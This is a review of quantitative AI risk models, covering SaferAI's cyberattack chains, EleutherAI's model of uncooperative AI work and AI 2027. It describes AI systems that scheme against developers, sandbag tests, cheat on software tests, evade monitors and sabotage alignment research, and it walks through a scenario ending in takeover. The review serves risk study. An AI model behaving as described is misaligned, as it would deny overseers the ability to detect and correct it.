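where *a* and *b* are the lowest and highest possible values and *m* is the most likely one. As a rough illustration, treating the low and high figures in the table as the limits gives an average of 13.5 gangs, 229 attempts and $0.92 million per success. With the chance of success still at 6.4%, the expected harm becomes about $182 million a year, against $102 million from the best guesses. The high figures lie further from the best guesses than the low ones do, so they pull every average up.

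The next table shows SaferAI's estimates of how AI would change this chain. The estimates come from simulated experts, which are language models answering in the role of specialists. The first column of figures is for the best AI systems of October 2025, and the second is for a system that can do every task in both benchmarks.

| | AI of October 2025 | AI that completes both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
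| Number of gangs, most likely value | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year, most likely value | 215 | 250 |
| Total yearly harm, 5th percentile | $9 million | $30 million |
| Total yearly harm, most likely value | $103 million | $196 million |
| Total yearly harm, 95th percentile | $1.7 billion | $2.9 billion |

Comparing the $103 million with the baseline of $102 million doesn't show whether AI had an effect, because the baseline is a simple product of best guesses and the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution. The two columns can be compared, and the most likely harm nearly doubles between them. But within the first column, the high estimate is about 200 times the low one, so the expected change from better AI is small compared with the uncertainty about the harm itself.

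### Nine specialists and five personas

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed. For this ransomware model, each estimated ten factors at five levels of difficulty, then did so again after the discussion. According to the methodology paper, the work can take up to a month, part-time, for a single model. Human experts therefore estimated the uplift only for this model.

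The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 make the estimates for the other eight. They gave it descriptions of five specialists with different backgrounds and had it answer as each one. One human specialist then looked through all the simulated estimates for implausible values.

Human and simulated experts both worked on the ransomware model. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were often lower, by up to 70%. These gaps compound because the model multiplies the factors. The human experts expected much larger increases in total harm, in some cases more than ten times as large.

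The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, but this is only weak evidence that they were right, because all five were the same language model. They sometimes predicted less uplift from an AI system that could do a harder task, although their prompt specified that it could also do all the easier ones. The humans made odd estimates too. One gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently ignoring it, and another gave the same figure at every level of difficulty.

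The AI of October 2025 raised the expected harm in seven of the nine models. The largest increase was in the scenario where amateurs trick companies into paying false invoices. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people. The simulated experts justified the increase by pointing out that AI could already write personalised emails and gather information about targets, so this result probably depends more on their general knowledge than on any test score.

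The expected harm fell in the other two, espionage by state agencies and ransomware attacks on large companies. According to Murray and colleagues, this was because the simulated experts predicted that the AI tools of the time would mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, and because they gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. Such ranges lower the average even if the best guess stays the same. In the ransomware example, replacing a range of 1 to 40 gangs with one of 5 to 15 would cut the average from 13.5 to 10 without changing the most likely number. At least part of the fall therefore comes from the way language models express uncertainty.

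The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, which they consider more useful for comparing risks and setting priorities. The models did not show that AI consistently helps weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. No single factor drove the increases, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main one.

### Networks, bands and costs

SaferAI draws each chain as a Bayesian network but uses it mainly to multiply estimates. The network cannot, for example, calculate how likely one step was to succeed given that another did. In January 2026, Jackson and her co-authors proposed using Bayesian networks to set the thresholds at which a cyber risk becomes unacceptable. They write that these networks show which causes affect which steps, and can combine different kinds of evidence and update the estimate when more arrives.

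Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a new AI system would seriously help a certain kind of attacker. The system then gets a high benchmark score, which 80% of systems that give such help would get, compared with 30% of the others. By Bayes' rule, the probability rises from 20% to 40%. In a later trial, novices who use the system do no better than those without it, a result expected for 30% of systems that give such help and 90% of the others. The probability falls to 18%. A regulator with a 25% limit on this probability would have stopped the system after the benchmark and allowed it after the trial. If the limit had applied only to the benchmark score, the trial would not have changed the decision.

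All of these numbers are invented, and someone would have to supply real ones. Jackson and colleagues say that well-calibrated expert estimates are hard to get for such networks, and that the calculations become difficult as the networks grow. SaferAI's simpler design avoids much of this work, but experts must make new estimates whenever a new kind of evidence arrives.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) starts from the AI system rather than from known attacks. As Jackson and colleagues describe the method, assessors consider the system's capabilities, knowledge and affordances (what its tools and permissions allow it to do), and the parts of society it could affect. They ask how each could lead to harm, including through incompetence, and trace the paths both forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. They then assign each risk to likelihood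 and severity bands that span orders of magnitude.

This search is more likely than SaferAI's to find a danger that has never occurred, because it does not favour attacks with a long history. Murray and colleagues object that it can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. The bands also suit the evidence. A range of $9 million to $1.7 billion already spans a factor of more than 100, and a more precise figure would imply knowledge that nobody has. But a precaution that halved a risk could leave it in the same band.

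Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) measure costs instead of probabilities. They used more than 12,000 real cases in which attackers tried to use AI, and estimated how much AI reduces the cost of each expensive step in an attack. Murray and colleagues consider probabilities easier to apply to other kinds of risk, but concede that costs may give a simpler measure of uplift.

The European Union's Code of Practice accompanies the AI Act's rules for providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Measure 3.3 of the Code calls on signatories to model systemic risks using "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code does not define the term and that specialists disagree on what it means. A company could therefore plausibly comply with a written chain of events, a table of bands or a Monte Carlo simulation, and regulators would struggle to compare the results.

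Touzet and colleagues suggest that regulators require developers to produce scenario-based models, have independent experts audit them, and compare the results with a level of risk set in advance. The US Federal Aviation Administration sets such a level for aviation, requiring that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. An agreed limit for AI would be of little use while the estimates are so wide. If a regulator allowed $150 million of harm a year from the ransomware scenario, the estimated range for the AI of October 2025 would extend above and below that limit.

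### Misuse and loss of control

Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover the four risks that the EU Code treats as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. So far they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. They argue that the other risks also have an actor, a series of steps and a measurable harm.

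This is plausible for misuse, where the actor is a person. Researchers have already estimated, for example, how much the risk of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would rise if AI allowed more science students to make dangerous viruses. They can start from the number of people who have tried something similar and estimate how AI would change it.

Loss of control has no pre-AI baseline like the one for criminal attacks on companies, because AI systems could not escape human control before they existed. Murray and colleagues say only that the baseline step applies "somewhat differently" here. Their cyber report describes the same problem for new types of attack. If there were no attackers or attempts in the past, experts cannot estimate how much AI multiplies their number and must choose an absolute number instead.

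An AI system's motives are also less clear than a ransomware gang's. Researchers can estimate how many gangs exist, and the gangs' interest in money explains much of what they do. How often an AI system would try to escape control depends on its training, and the rates measured in experiments so far vary greatly between training runs. Cybench and BountyBench give no indication of this rate because they measure only what a system can do.

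A system that tried to escape control might also hide its abilities in tests, and testers might fail to bring out everything a system can do. Murray and colleagues expect these two possibilities to lower the estimates in every risk model at once, and they think the effect would outweigh any other parameter. For example, suppose a chain gives $100 million of harm a year, but there is a 10% chance that the system is hiding abilities that would raise the figure to $2 billion. The expected harm is then $290 million a year, and the possible hidden abilities account for $190 million of it.

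Murray and colleagues do not claim that the method works for diffuse risks that build up over time, such as disruption of the labour market. The gradual handover of decisions that Sienicki and Sienicki describe is a risk of this kind, with no first event to count and no single attempt that succeeds or fails.

Efforts in 2026 to quantify loss of control do not close these gaps. Huang and colleagues' loss-of-control score could provide evidence for some steps of a chain, and Sienicki and Sienicki's framework could supply the steps for detection and recovery. An analyst who combined the two would still have to guess how often systems make attempts in ordinary use and how often an undetected attempt leads to lasting harm.

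### What the totals leave out

Jackson and colleagues report that some workshop participants regard totals like these as lower bounds, and SaferAI's papers contain several reasons to agree. In a fault tree, analysts can add a small "leak" probability for causes they have not thought of. SaferAI set it to zero to keep the models simple. If gangs in the ransomware scenario had a further 3% chance of succeeding by some route outside the model, their chance of success would rise from 6.4% to 9.2%, and the expected harm would rise by 44%.

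The scenarios are also narrow. The researchers had to specify the attacker, target and method in detail before anyone could estimate the factors, so each model covers a small part of the risk. The nine together do not add up to the total harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks, and they leave out entirely new kinds of attack. Murray and colleagues defend this omission over 12 months because such attacks are likely to be a small share of the total in that time, but the defence is weaker over the decades that a forecast of catastrophe would cover.

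The method is weakest on rare and extreme losses, which matter most for catastrophe. The experts estimate average damage and their uncertainty about that average, but not how much damage varies from one attack to the next. Suppose one successful attack in 10,000 spread out of control and cost $10 billion. This would add $1 million to the average damage per attack, more than doubling it. At 128 successes a year, such an attack would happen about once in 78 years, so ten years of records would probably contain none. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling these extremes separately, and add that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a given amount, which is the form a forecast of catastrophe would take.

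The use of simulated experts is another reason to expect the totals to be too low. They predicted less uplift than the human experts for the ransomware model, and in earlier experiments they seemed to match the more conservative human experts. If the same gap exists in the other eight models, their increases are also too small.

Other assumptions push the totals up. The models assume that safeguards don't stop any attacker from fully using the AI system, because determined attackers can get around most of them. They also leave out defenders' responses, such as using AI to find and repair flaws before attackers reach them. If safeguards kept half of the attackers from using a system, the estimated extra harm from that system would fall by roughly half. Murray and colleagues expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, but if a security company reacted quickly, the estimate for an ordinary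 type of attack could be too high within a year. The case for treating the estimates as a lower bound is therefore stronger for the whole range of possible harms, including the extremes, than for any one of the nine scenarios.

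## Simulating how AI misbehaviour spreads and is corrected

In SaferAI's event chains, one attack does not change the odds of the next, and an AI system never affects later systems. Loss of control may depend on such effects, because AI systems already do part of the work of building and checking their successors. Misbehaving systems could pass their flaws on to the next generation, while well-behaved ones could help developers find and remove them. EleutherAI's model of AI governability simulates both processes together over time, which probably makes it the closest attempt so far at an integrated model of loss of control. However, it calculates the share of AI work on building new AI that is "uncooperative", not the probability of catastrophe.

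### Two kinds of work and a clock without years

AI work counts as uncooperative if it has two properties: thorough later audits with better methods would flag it as misbehaviour, and it tends to pass both properties on to later systems. All other AI work counts as cooperative. The model counts tasks, so a system that misbehaves in 5% of its tasks contributes 5% of its work to the uncooperative pool and 95% to the cooperative pool.

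Three variables in the model describe work: the uncooperative share of AI work (*q<sub>u</sub>*), the cooperative share (*q<sub>c</sub>*), and the amount of human work relative to AI work (*q<sub>h</sub>*). Three more describe the ways AI can misbehave: the share that developers have documented but not fixed (*b*), the share they have fixed (*s*), and the share they cannot detect (*e*). These shares start at 22%, 28% and 50%, respectively.

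The model measures time by the growth of AI work. If *A* is the amount of AI work and *A*₀ its starting value, time is ln(*A*/*A*₀), which increases by 0.69 each time AI work doubles. EleutherAI assumes that anything that speeds up AI development speeds up both pools equally, so the speed cancels out of the equations for the shares. If AI work doubles every three months, the shares go through the same sequence as they would if it doubled every year, but four times as fast.

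On this clock, the uncooperative share changes according to

$$q_u' = \gamma\left(\frac{F_u}{F} - q_u\right), \qquad F_u = (1-C)\,\big[k\,(q_c+q_h) + w\,q_u\big]$$

Here *F* is all newly produced work and *F<sub>u</sub>* is the uncooperative part, so the share moves towards the uncooperative fraction of new work. The turnover rate γ sets how quickly new systems replace old ones. Leakage, *k*, is the fraction of cooperative and human effort that produces uncooperative work by accident. The model allows different leakage for humans and AI, but the central estimates are equal. The self-reproduction rate *w* measures how well uncooperative work copies itself compared with cooperative work. *C* is the fraction of misbehaviour that developers have learned to correct, *s*/(*b* + *s* + *e*).

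Three more equations determine *C*:

$$b' = m - (1+\rho)\,b, \qquad s' = \rho b - s, \qquad e' = n - e$$

Here *m* is newly documented problems and *n* is new undetected ones, both relative to the amount of newly produced work. Developers fix documented problems at the rate ρ. Growth in AI work also dilutes all three stocks, which accounts for the 1 in the first equation and the last term in the other two. New undetected problems arise because every increase in automation brings unfamiliar behaviour that existing audits miss, and because uncooperative systems try to evade detection.

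The coupling between the two sets of equations matters most. Cooperative AI and humans do the monitoring and uncooperative AI deliberately evades it, so a larger uncooperative share means less monitoring and more evasion. This lowers *C*, which lets the uncooperative share grow further.

### A case that can be solved by hand

The equations become much simpler without human work and with *w* = 1 and *C* held constant. Suppose also that correction turns misbehaving work into useful work and never discards any. If *u* is the uncooperative share, the cooperative pool leaks *k*(1 − *u*) and the uncooperative pool reproduces itself, adding *u*. Correction then removes a fraction *C* of both. The share stops changing when

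$$u = (1-C)\,\big[k(1-u) + u\big], \qquad \text{so} \qquad u = \frac{(1-C)\,k}{1-(1-C)(1-k)}$$

With a leakage of 10%, the uncooperative share settles at 0.05/0.55, or about 9%, if developers correct half of all misbehaviour, and at 0.07/0.37, or about 19%, if they correct only 30%. In the second case, a share that starts at 5% would be 10% after all the systems have been replaced once, 13% after they have been replaced twice and 15% after three times.

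With no correction, the formula gives 100% for any leakage above zero. In the model, cooperative work sometimes becomes uncooperative by accident but the reverse never happens, so even a tiny leakage rate eventually makes all the work uncooperative. Much of the danger in the model therefore comes from the assumption that good behaviour decays without attention and bad behaviour does not. EleutherAI defends this assumption on the grounds that subverting oversight is often useful to a system for some other purpose, so models can pick it up without anyone training them to do it.

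EleutherAI's central estimates are a leakage of 6.2% and a corrected fraction that starts at 28%. The simple formula gives 14% for these values, while the full model settles at about 25%. The formula omits two effects that account for the gap. By the time the uncooperative share reaches 25%, evasion has lowered the corrected fraction to about 19%, which alone raises the formula's answer to 21%. In the full model, 70% of corrected work is also thrown away, as when a filter blocks an output, which shrinks the total and so raises the uncooperative share.

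### Where the numbers come from

David Johnston, the main author, reports that AI assistants gathered most of the evidence and that people made the final judgements.

| Quantity | Central value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour that developers observe today | 2.5% of tasks | OpenAI's monitoring of its models' reasoning in real use; Google DeepMind's simulated coding and research tasks |
| Share of misbehaviour detected | 50% | Tests in which monitors caught 30 to 90% of hidden side tasks; rates at which organisations detect their own security breaches |
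| True uncooperative share | 5% | The first row divided by the second |
| Fix rate, ρ | 1.27 | Audit scores in five of Anthropic's system cards |
| Turnover, γ | 1.75 | A major model release about every six months |
| Leakage, *k* | 6.2% | Calculated so that today's uncooperative share is stable |
| Self-reproduction, *w* | 1 | Theoretical argument |
| Advantage of evasion over monitoring | 2 | Theoretical argument |

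Developers publish a system card with a new model, which includes the results of safety tests. Anthropic's cards report scores for several generations of models on the same audit, and the misbehaviour score halved about every four months. EleutherAI estimates that AI work doubles about every five months, and dividing five by four gives roughly the fix rate in the table. But the falling scores don't necessarily mean that developers removed the behaviour, because newer models may also be better at recognising an audit.

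DeepMind's figure has a similar weakness. Its models sabotaged 2 to 3% of the simulated tasks, but only a fraction of a percent when the scenarios were more realistic. On the other hand, EleutherAI notes that models cheat more on difficult problems, and AI research probably contains more of those than ordinary use does. It did not adjust for either effect.

The value for self-reproduction has the least support. In theory, if uncooperative systems found a good way to shape their successors, cooperative ones could copy it, so neither side would have a lasting advantage. But in a companion post, *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control*, David Johnston estimates self-propagation today at "almost none". The model still treats all the misbehaviour that developers observe as if it reproduced itself, because he expects more of it to do so in future. This choice strongly affects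 the result. If only a tenth of the observed misbehaviour reproduces itself, the uncooperative share settles at about 1.5% instead of 25%.

### What tips the result

EleutherAI calls a path high-risk if the share exceeds 10%, a somewhat arbitrary threshold. On the central path, the share crosses 10% when AI does about ten times as much development work as humans. If AI work keeps doubling every five months, that happens about 1.4 years after it first equals human work. The share then rises slowly and passes 20% only several years later.

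| Change to the central estimates | Long-run uncooperative share |
|---|---|
| None | About 25% |
| Uncooperative work reproduces 3 to 4% better | Full takeover |
| Uncooperative work reproduces at least 30% worse | Below 10% |
| Leakage half as high | Below 10% |
| About three times as much monitoring | Below 10% |
| Documented problems fixed about six times as fast | Below 10% |
| Documented problems fixed almost instantly | About 8% |
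| A different share today, or different leakage from human work | About 25% |

Developers can fix only what they have detected, which limits the benefit of faster fixing. More monitoring raises that limit, so a threefold increase in monitoring achieves as much as a sixfold increase in fixing speed. The last row also matters for policy. Human work shrinks toward zero as a share of the total, so a careful start helps in the long run only if it changes how AI systems later build and monitor one another.

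The result is so sensitive to self-reproduction because correction weakens as the uncooperative share rises. If half of all AI work were already uncooperative, the equations with central estimates would make about 49% of new work uncooperative, just low enough for the share to fall. If uncooperative work reproduced 4% better, the figure would rise slightly above 50% and the share would keep growing. No existing experiment could measure self-reproduction to within 4%. EleutherAI doubts that a single experiment ever could, because the rate depends on the best strategy that uncooperative systems discover in the real world.

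To show the spread of outcomes, EleutherAI drew seven of the parameters at random, as the ozone groups did with their rate constants, and discarded draws in which detection was changing implausibly fast. About 35% of the sampled worlds stayed below the 10% line. Allowing leakage and self-reproduction to fluctuate lowered this to between 20 and 29%, because bad spells are more likely than good ones to have permanent effects. The 35% should not be read as the probability that people keep control, because the ranges are mostly judgements. In 18% of the draws, EleutherAI set leakage very high, between 22 and 95%, to include worlds in which alignment is extremely hard. Weighting those worlds differently would change the percentage.

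The sampled worlds are more useful for studying whether people would notice the danger. If observed misbehaviour is no higher than today's when AI work equals human work, the chance of staying below the line rises from 35% to 60%. If it is higher, the chance falls to 29%. When AI does five times as much work as humans, the corresponding chances are 79% and 22%. But every good path in the sample had a bad path whose observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the good path's throughout, so low observed misbehaviour never proved that a world was safe.

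### One supported prediction

If audits improve, an unchanged model should look worse when auditors test it again. David Johnston followed individual models through successive Anthropic system cards, which used newer versions of the auditing toolkit Petri, and found that the models' misbehaviour scores tended to rise. He had AI models read the scores off the cards' bar charts, with an error of 0.1 to 0.2 on a scale from 1 to 10.

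This supports the model, but only a part of it that few people would dispute. If audits are improving, we would expect the same rise even if misbehaviour could not spread from one AI system to another. The AI model that judged the audits also changed with each card, and a harsher judge would have raised the scores too. A commenter on the companion post similarly objected that more detections cannot show more misbehaviour unless researchers also track how often the detector raises a false alarm.

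EleutherAI also makes a riskier prediction: if developers do not increase their safety efforts, the trend in observed misbehaviour should bend upwards as AI takes over more of the work, and researchers should find misbehaviour passing between models. That would be evidence for self-reproduction, on which the result depends heavily.

Three of the limits that EleutherAI lists affect the long-run result most. First, leakage, self-reproduction and the rate of fixing stay constant, however capable AI becomes. Second, policy stays constant, so a company does not respond even if it sees misbehaviour double. Third, the equations assume that uncooperative systems are a small minority that can hide but not sabotage the others. This last assumption becomes doubtful at roughly the 10% line, so the central result of 25% lies where the model is least reliable. The model also never corrects cooperative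 work by mistake, so it understates the harm that correction would do.

David Johnston writes that he does not put much weight on the outputs as predictions. He would rather use a refined version of the model as a warning instrument, with a green zone in which misbehaviour is rare and measurable and an orange zone that triggers a response. It would only need to work while cooperative systems are a large majority, when the equations are also most credible. The proposal still depends on catching systems that behave well until they can do serious damage unseen, and he offers reasons why developers might catch them but no proof.

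### Simulating the speed of AI progress

EleutherAI's clock does not show how many years any of this would take. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose takeoff figures appeared earlier, studies timing with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which simulates how quickly AI could automate the research that improves AI.

Its inputs are projections of the computing power and human staff of a leading AI company. The company uses its computing power to train models, run experiments and run AI programmers. Research makes the software more efficient, and efficiency multiplied by computing power gives "effective compute", which represents capability. More capable AI then does more of the research, creating a feedback loop.

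The simulation has three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding until it becomes an "Automated Coder", which could replace a company's whole programming staff. In the second, it improves at what the group calls research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, until it matches the best human researcher. In the third, AI improves itself without human researchers. The simulation outputs a date for each milestone and the time between them. In 38% of the simulations, better research taste alone made each doubling of research speed arrive sooner than the last.

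METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reduces the feedback to a few lines. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, published it as a note by Thomas Kwa. Software efficiency *S* grows at the rate

$$S' = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} K^{\zeta}\, S^{\,1-\beta}$$

Here *L* is human labour, *K* is computing power and *f* is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. The fraction *f* rises along an S-shaped curve as *K* × *S* grows. People work only on the tasks that AI cannot do, so automating 99% of tasks puts a hundred times as much human effort into each remaining one. The exponent α reduces this benefit because researchers still have to wait for experiments. With α at 0.2, near the middle of Kwa's range, a hundred times the effort per task makes research only 2.5 times as fast. The exponent β represents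 how much harder improvements become as the easy ones run out.

Kwa wrote this version, which has eight parameters, partly as a criticism of the original, which has 33. He found that changing one of the original's parameters could move the predicted arrival of an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the one before. The time horizon is METR's measure of the longest tasks an AI system can complete, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Kwa thinks time horizons are too poorly defined to settle the parameter's value, so his model doesn't use them. Its median date for 99% automation of AI research is 2032, and he concludes that the original's main results hold up fairly well in the simpler model.

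The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two models may agree because they share assumptions, just as the six ozone groups shared one set of rate constants. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the work, and his parameter values are educated guesses, taken partly from other forecasting models. He also thinks a test against past data is probably impossible, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

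The group's revisions show how much such a model's forecast depends on its structure. The group's previous model put a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than an Automated Coder, in January 2027 with median parameters. The 2025 version put it in December 2031. About two of the five years came from giving partly automated research a smaller effect, partly because the earlier model had neglected diminishing returns and contained a programming error. Another year came from adding experiments as a limit on progress. The new equations accounted for more of the change than newly observed AI performance did.

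Forecast dates have since moved earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved modeller Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses" and added two alternatives, AI companies' revenue and the speed-up that AI gives their programmers. METR then estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. After that, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that an AI researcher better than any human would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down.

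Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at under 50%. The technology writer Ramez Naam makes a more basic criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and he argues that real work is messier. Data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks than the forecasts imply. Between June and October, the task length at which OpenAI's systems succeeded 80% of the time also grew far more slowly than projected. This is strong evidence against a model anchored to time horizons and weaker evidence against one anchored to the speed of programmers, although it raises the question of how far that speed-up extends to the rest of research.

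### What joining the two would require

One model simulates how fast AI work grows, and the other simulates how its composition changes as it grows. Joining them would first require a shared estimate of how much work AI does now. EleutherAI estimates that AI currently speeds up development by 20%, which means AI does a fifth as much work as humans and would match them in about a year. Lifland and colleagues interpret METR's estimate for Anthropic as a speed-up of about 1.7 times. That would mean AI does 70% as much work as humans and, if its work doubled at the same pace, would match them in two or three months.

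The difference affects where the uncooperative share settles as well as the timing. EleutherAI calculates leakage as the amount that would keep today's uncooperative share steady at 5%. If AI already does more of the work, self-reproduction accounts for more of that 5% and leakage for less. Repeating the calculation with the higher speed-up lowers leakage by about a fifth, and the uncooperative share then settles near 18% instead of 25%.

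Anyone building a joined model would also have to decide which processes speed up along with AI. EleutherAI assumes that all of them do, including the fixing of known problems. Speed then cancels out of the equations, but it would not if an important process ran at a human pace. Suppose that fixing depends on human reviewers, so that half of the known misbehaviour still disappears every four months however fast AI work grows. If AI work then began to double every two months instead of every five, the fix rate relative to AI growth, ρ, would fall from 1.27 to 0.5. With half of all misbehaviour detected, developers would correct 17% of it instead of 28%, and the central path would end in full takeover.

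The AI Futures Model also has no variable for whether the AI systems doing research are trustworthy, so a system that deliberately does poor safety research counts the same as one that does it well. A combined model would subtract from research output both sabotaged work and work that filters discard. It would also need a rule for how companies and governments respond to warnings, because the AI Futures Project's forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown and EleutherAI holds safety effort constant. Leakage and self-reproduction would have to change with capability, which requires measurements across model generations that researchers have only begun to make.

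Even then, the result would be an uncooperative share for each year. A 25% share might consist mostly of AI systems that cheat on software tests and teach their successors to do the same, or it might include a few that are trying to escape human control. Turning the share into a chance of catastrophe would require the probability that uncooperative work causes irreversible harm, which neither model includes.

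## Written scenarios and overall judgements in place of a model

Some researchers combine the mechanisms by judgement instead of simulation. They either write a scenario, a story that gives dates for events and shows how the mechanisms interact, or weigh all the evidence and reach an overall conclusion. Both methods can include things nobody has an equation for, such as how a government would react to the theft of an AI model.

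### How AI 2027 connects the mechanisms

The best-known written scenario is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it to make it more engaging. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its successive models, Agent-1 to Agent-4.

OpenBrain uses each model to speed up research on the next. In early 2026, its algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI's help. This rises to three times as fast in January 2027, ten times by June and 50 times by September. Algorithms account for only about half of normal AI progress, and computing power keeps growing at its usual speed, so overall progress in June is about five times as fast as normal.

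In the scenario AI 2027, AI models become more misaligned as they become more capable. The fictional company OpenBrain can check honesty only on narrow, well-defined tasks, so elsewhere its training rewards answers that merely look honest. Agent-3 tries to please its developers, but the more capable Agent-4 understands that its aims differ from theirs and is willing to scheme against them. Agent-3 has to monitor Agent-4, and by then the models reason in streams of numbers that people cannot read.

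In the scenario, China steals Agent-2 in February 2027 and is only two months behind by August, so competition limits the time for fixing any of this. Lifland describes the rest in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk. Researchers find signs that the AI is sabotaging alignment research, and a committee of officials and company staff votes on whether to slow down. In the ending the authors thought more likely, the company keeps racing, AI systems come to run the economy and the military, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with a bioweapon. In the other ending, the company switches to a safer design and humanity survives.

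A model combining these mechanisms would need to include how capability speeds up its own growth and weakens oversight, and how competition shortens the time for acting on what oversight finds. The authors calculated only some of these effects.

| Part of the story | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Computing power | A forecast made early and carried into the story |
| AI abilities up to the end of 2026 | Mostly straight-line extrapolation of trends |
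| Year in which AI automates coding | Close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began |
| Gaps between the later milestones | Partly a forecast of how much AI speeds up research |
| Agent-4's goals | The likeliest item on a list of hypotheses |
| The theft, the vote and the deal between China and the United States | The authors' judgement, informed by exercises and expert comments |

The forecasts of dates that accompany the story mainly explain the authors' reasoning. They finished these forecasts late, and Lifland says that moving the story to 2028 or doubling the takeoff speed would have taken a lot of rewriting. The ozone groups could change an emission rate and rerun their model, but a story has to be rewritten by hand, so its authors can't easily find out which assumptions the ending depends on.

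AI 2027 states that misalignment would be much easier to notice if the first AI systems to automate research still reasoned in mostly faithful English, and that its story would then be "importantly different and more optimistic". The scenario has developers abandoning readable reasoning by about April 2027, a date that was guessed rather than computed by a model.

The closest thing to rerunning the story is a four-hour exercise in which 8 to 14 people play companies and governments. The AI Futures Project has run it more than 30 times, according to its *About Us* page. It starts in April 2027 of the story, the last point that the group considers close to a robust prediction. Most sessions end with superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, which follows human intentions in some sessions and is misaligned in others. Every session includes cyberattacks, some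 include an invasion of Taiwan, and occasionally one includes a world war. Since the starting point is always the same, sessions differ because of the players' choices and the organisers' rulings. In the written story, the authors made these decisions themselves.

### Why detail makes a story less probable

A story with more details can never be more probable than the same story with fewer, because each added detail rules out some possible futures. But details also make a story easier to picture, and people tend to mistake this for likelihood. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension. The second group's average estimate was more than three times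 as high, although a suspension could also have happened without an invasion.

Lifland accepts the trade-off. The team tried to make the story as plausible as it could at that level of detail, and for Agent-4's goals it chose a hypothesis that he remembers giving perhaps a 10 or 20% chance of being true. Choosing the most likely event at every step would also have produced an odd story. In his example, something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month. The most likely outcome in any one month is that nothing extraordinary happens, but the chance of at least one such event over two years is 52%. He suspects that the team included too few extraordinary events.

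The low probability of the exact story in *AI 2027* is weak evidence against a catastrophe, because many other stories could end the same way. Lifland thinks that once misaligned AI systems run everything, humanity's defeat is overdetermined, and the bioweapon in the story is just one way it could happen. The product of Carlsmith's probabilities was meant to cover most of the risk from power-seeking AI, but the probability of *AI 2027* coming true as written is only a lower bound on the risk, and much too low to be useful.

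While writing *AI 2027*, its authors tried for some time to write a good ending in which people had longer than a few months to solve alignment, but could not find political assumptions that seemed realistic. That four well-informed people could not imagine such an ending does not show that it is impossible. A review in Inference Magazine recommends reading *AI 2027* both as a step-by-step forecast and as speculative fiction that tries to win readers over to its authors' beliefs.

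### Grading the pace

Because the story has dates and figures, its authors could compare it with events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), they estimated how fast each measured quantity was moving compared with the story, and put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace.

| Prediction for 2025 | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
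| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading company is worth $500 billion | June | October |
| Leading US company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The authors got 65% by averaging the predictions within each category, such as computing power or revenue, and then averaging the categories. Averaging all 15 predictions directly gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which they consider a poor guide to how capable AI has become. At 65% of the pace, the takeoff that spans 2027 in the story would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved that period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

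In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the story again and estimated that progress was running at roughly 70 to 90% of the story's pace, with Kokotajlo using about 75%. At that pace, coding would be fully automated in mid-2027. The rise from 65% does not prove that progress sped up, because the group had also dropped the old predictions about mid-2025 test scores and late-2025 computing power, some of which had proved inaccurate. It judged the story's section on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", to be less accurate, since there was no sign that China's government had merged its AI projects.

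The story depends most on how much AI speeds up AI research, which is one of the hardest quantities to measure. It was behind schedule in the February grading, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start of the story. A randomised trial by METR found that programmers took longer with the AI tools of early 2025, while Anthropic's technical staff later reported a median doubling of their coding speed. By August, Kokotajlo was assuming a twofold speed-up, with a rough lower bound of 1.04 times.

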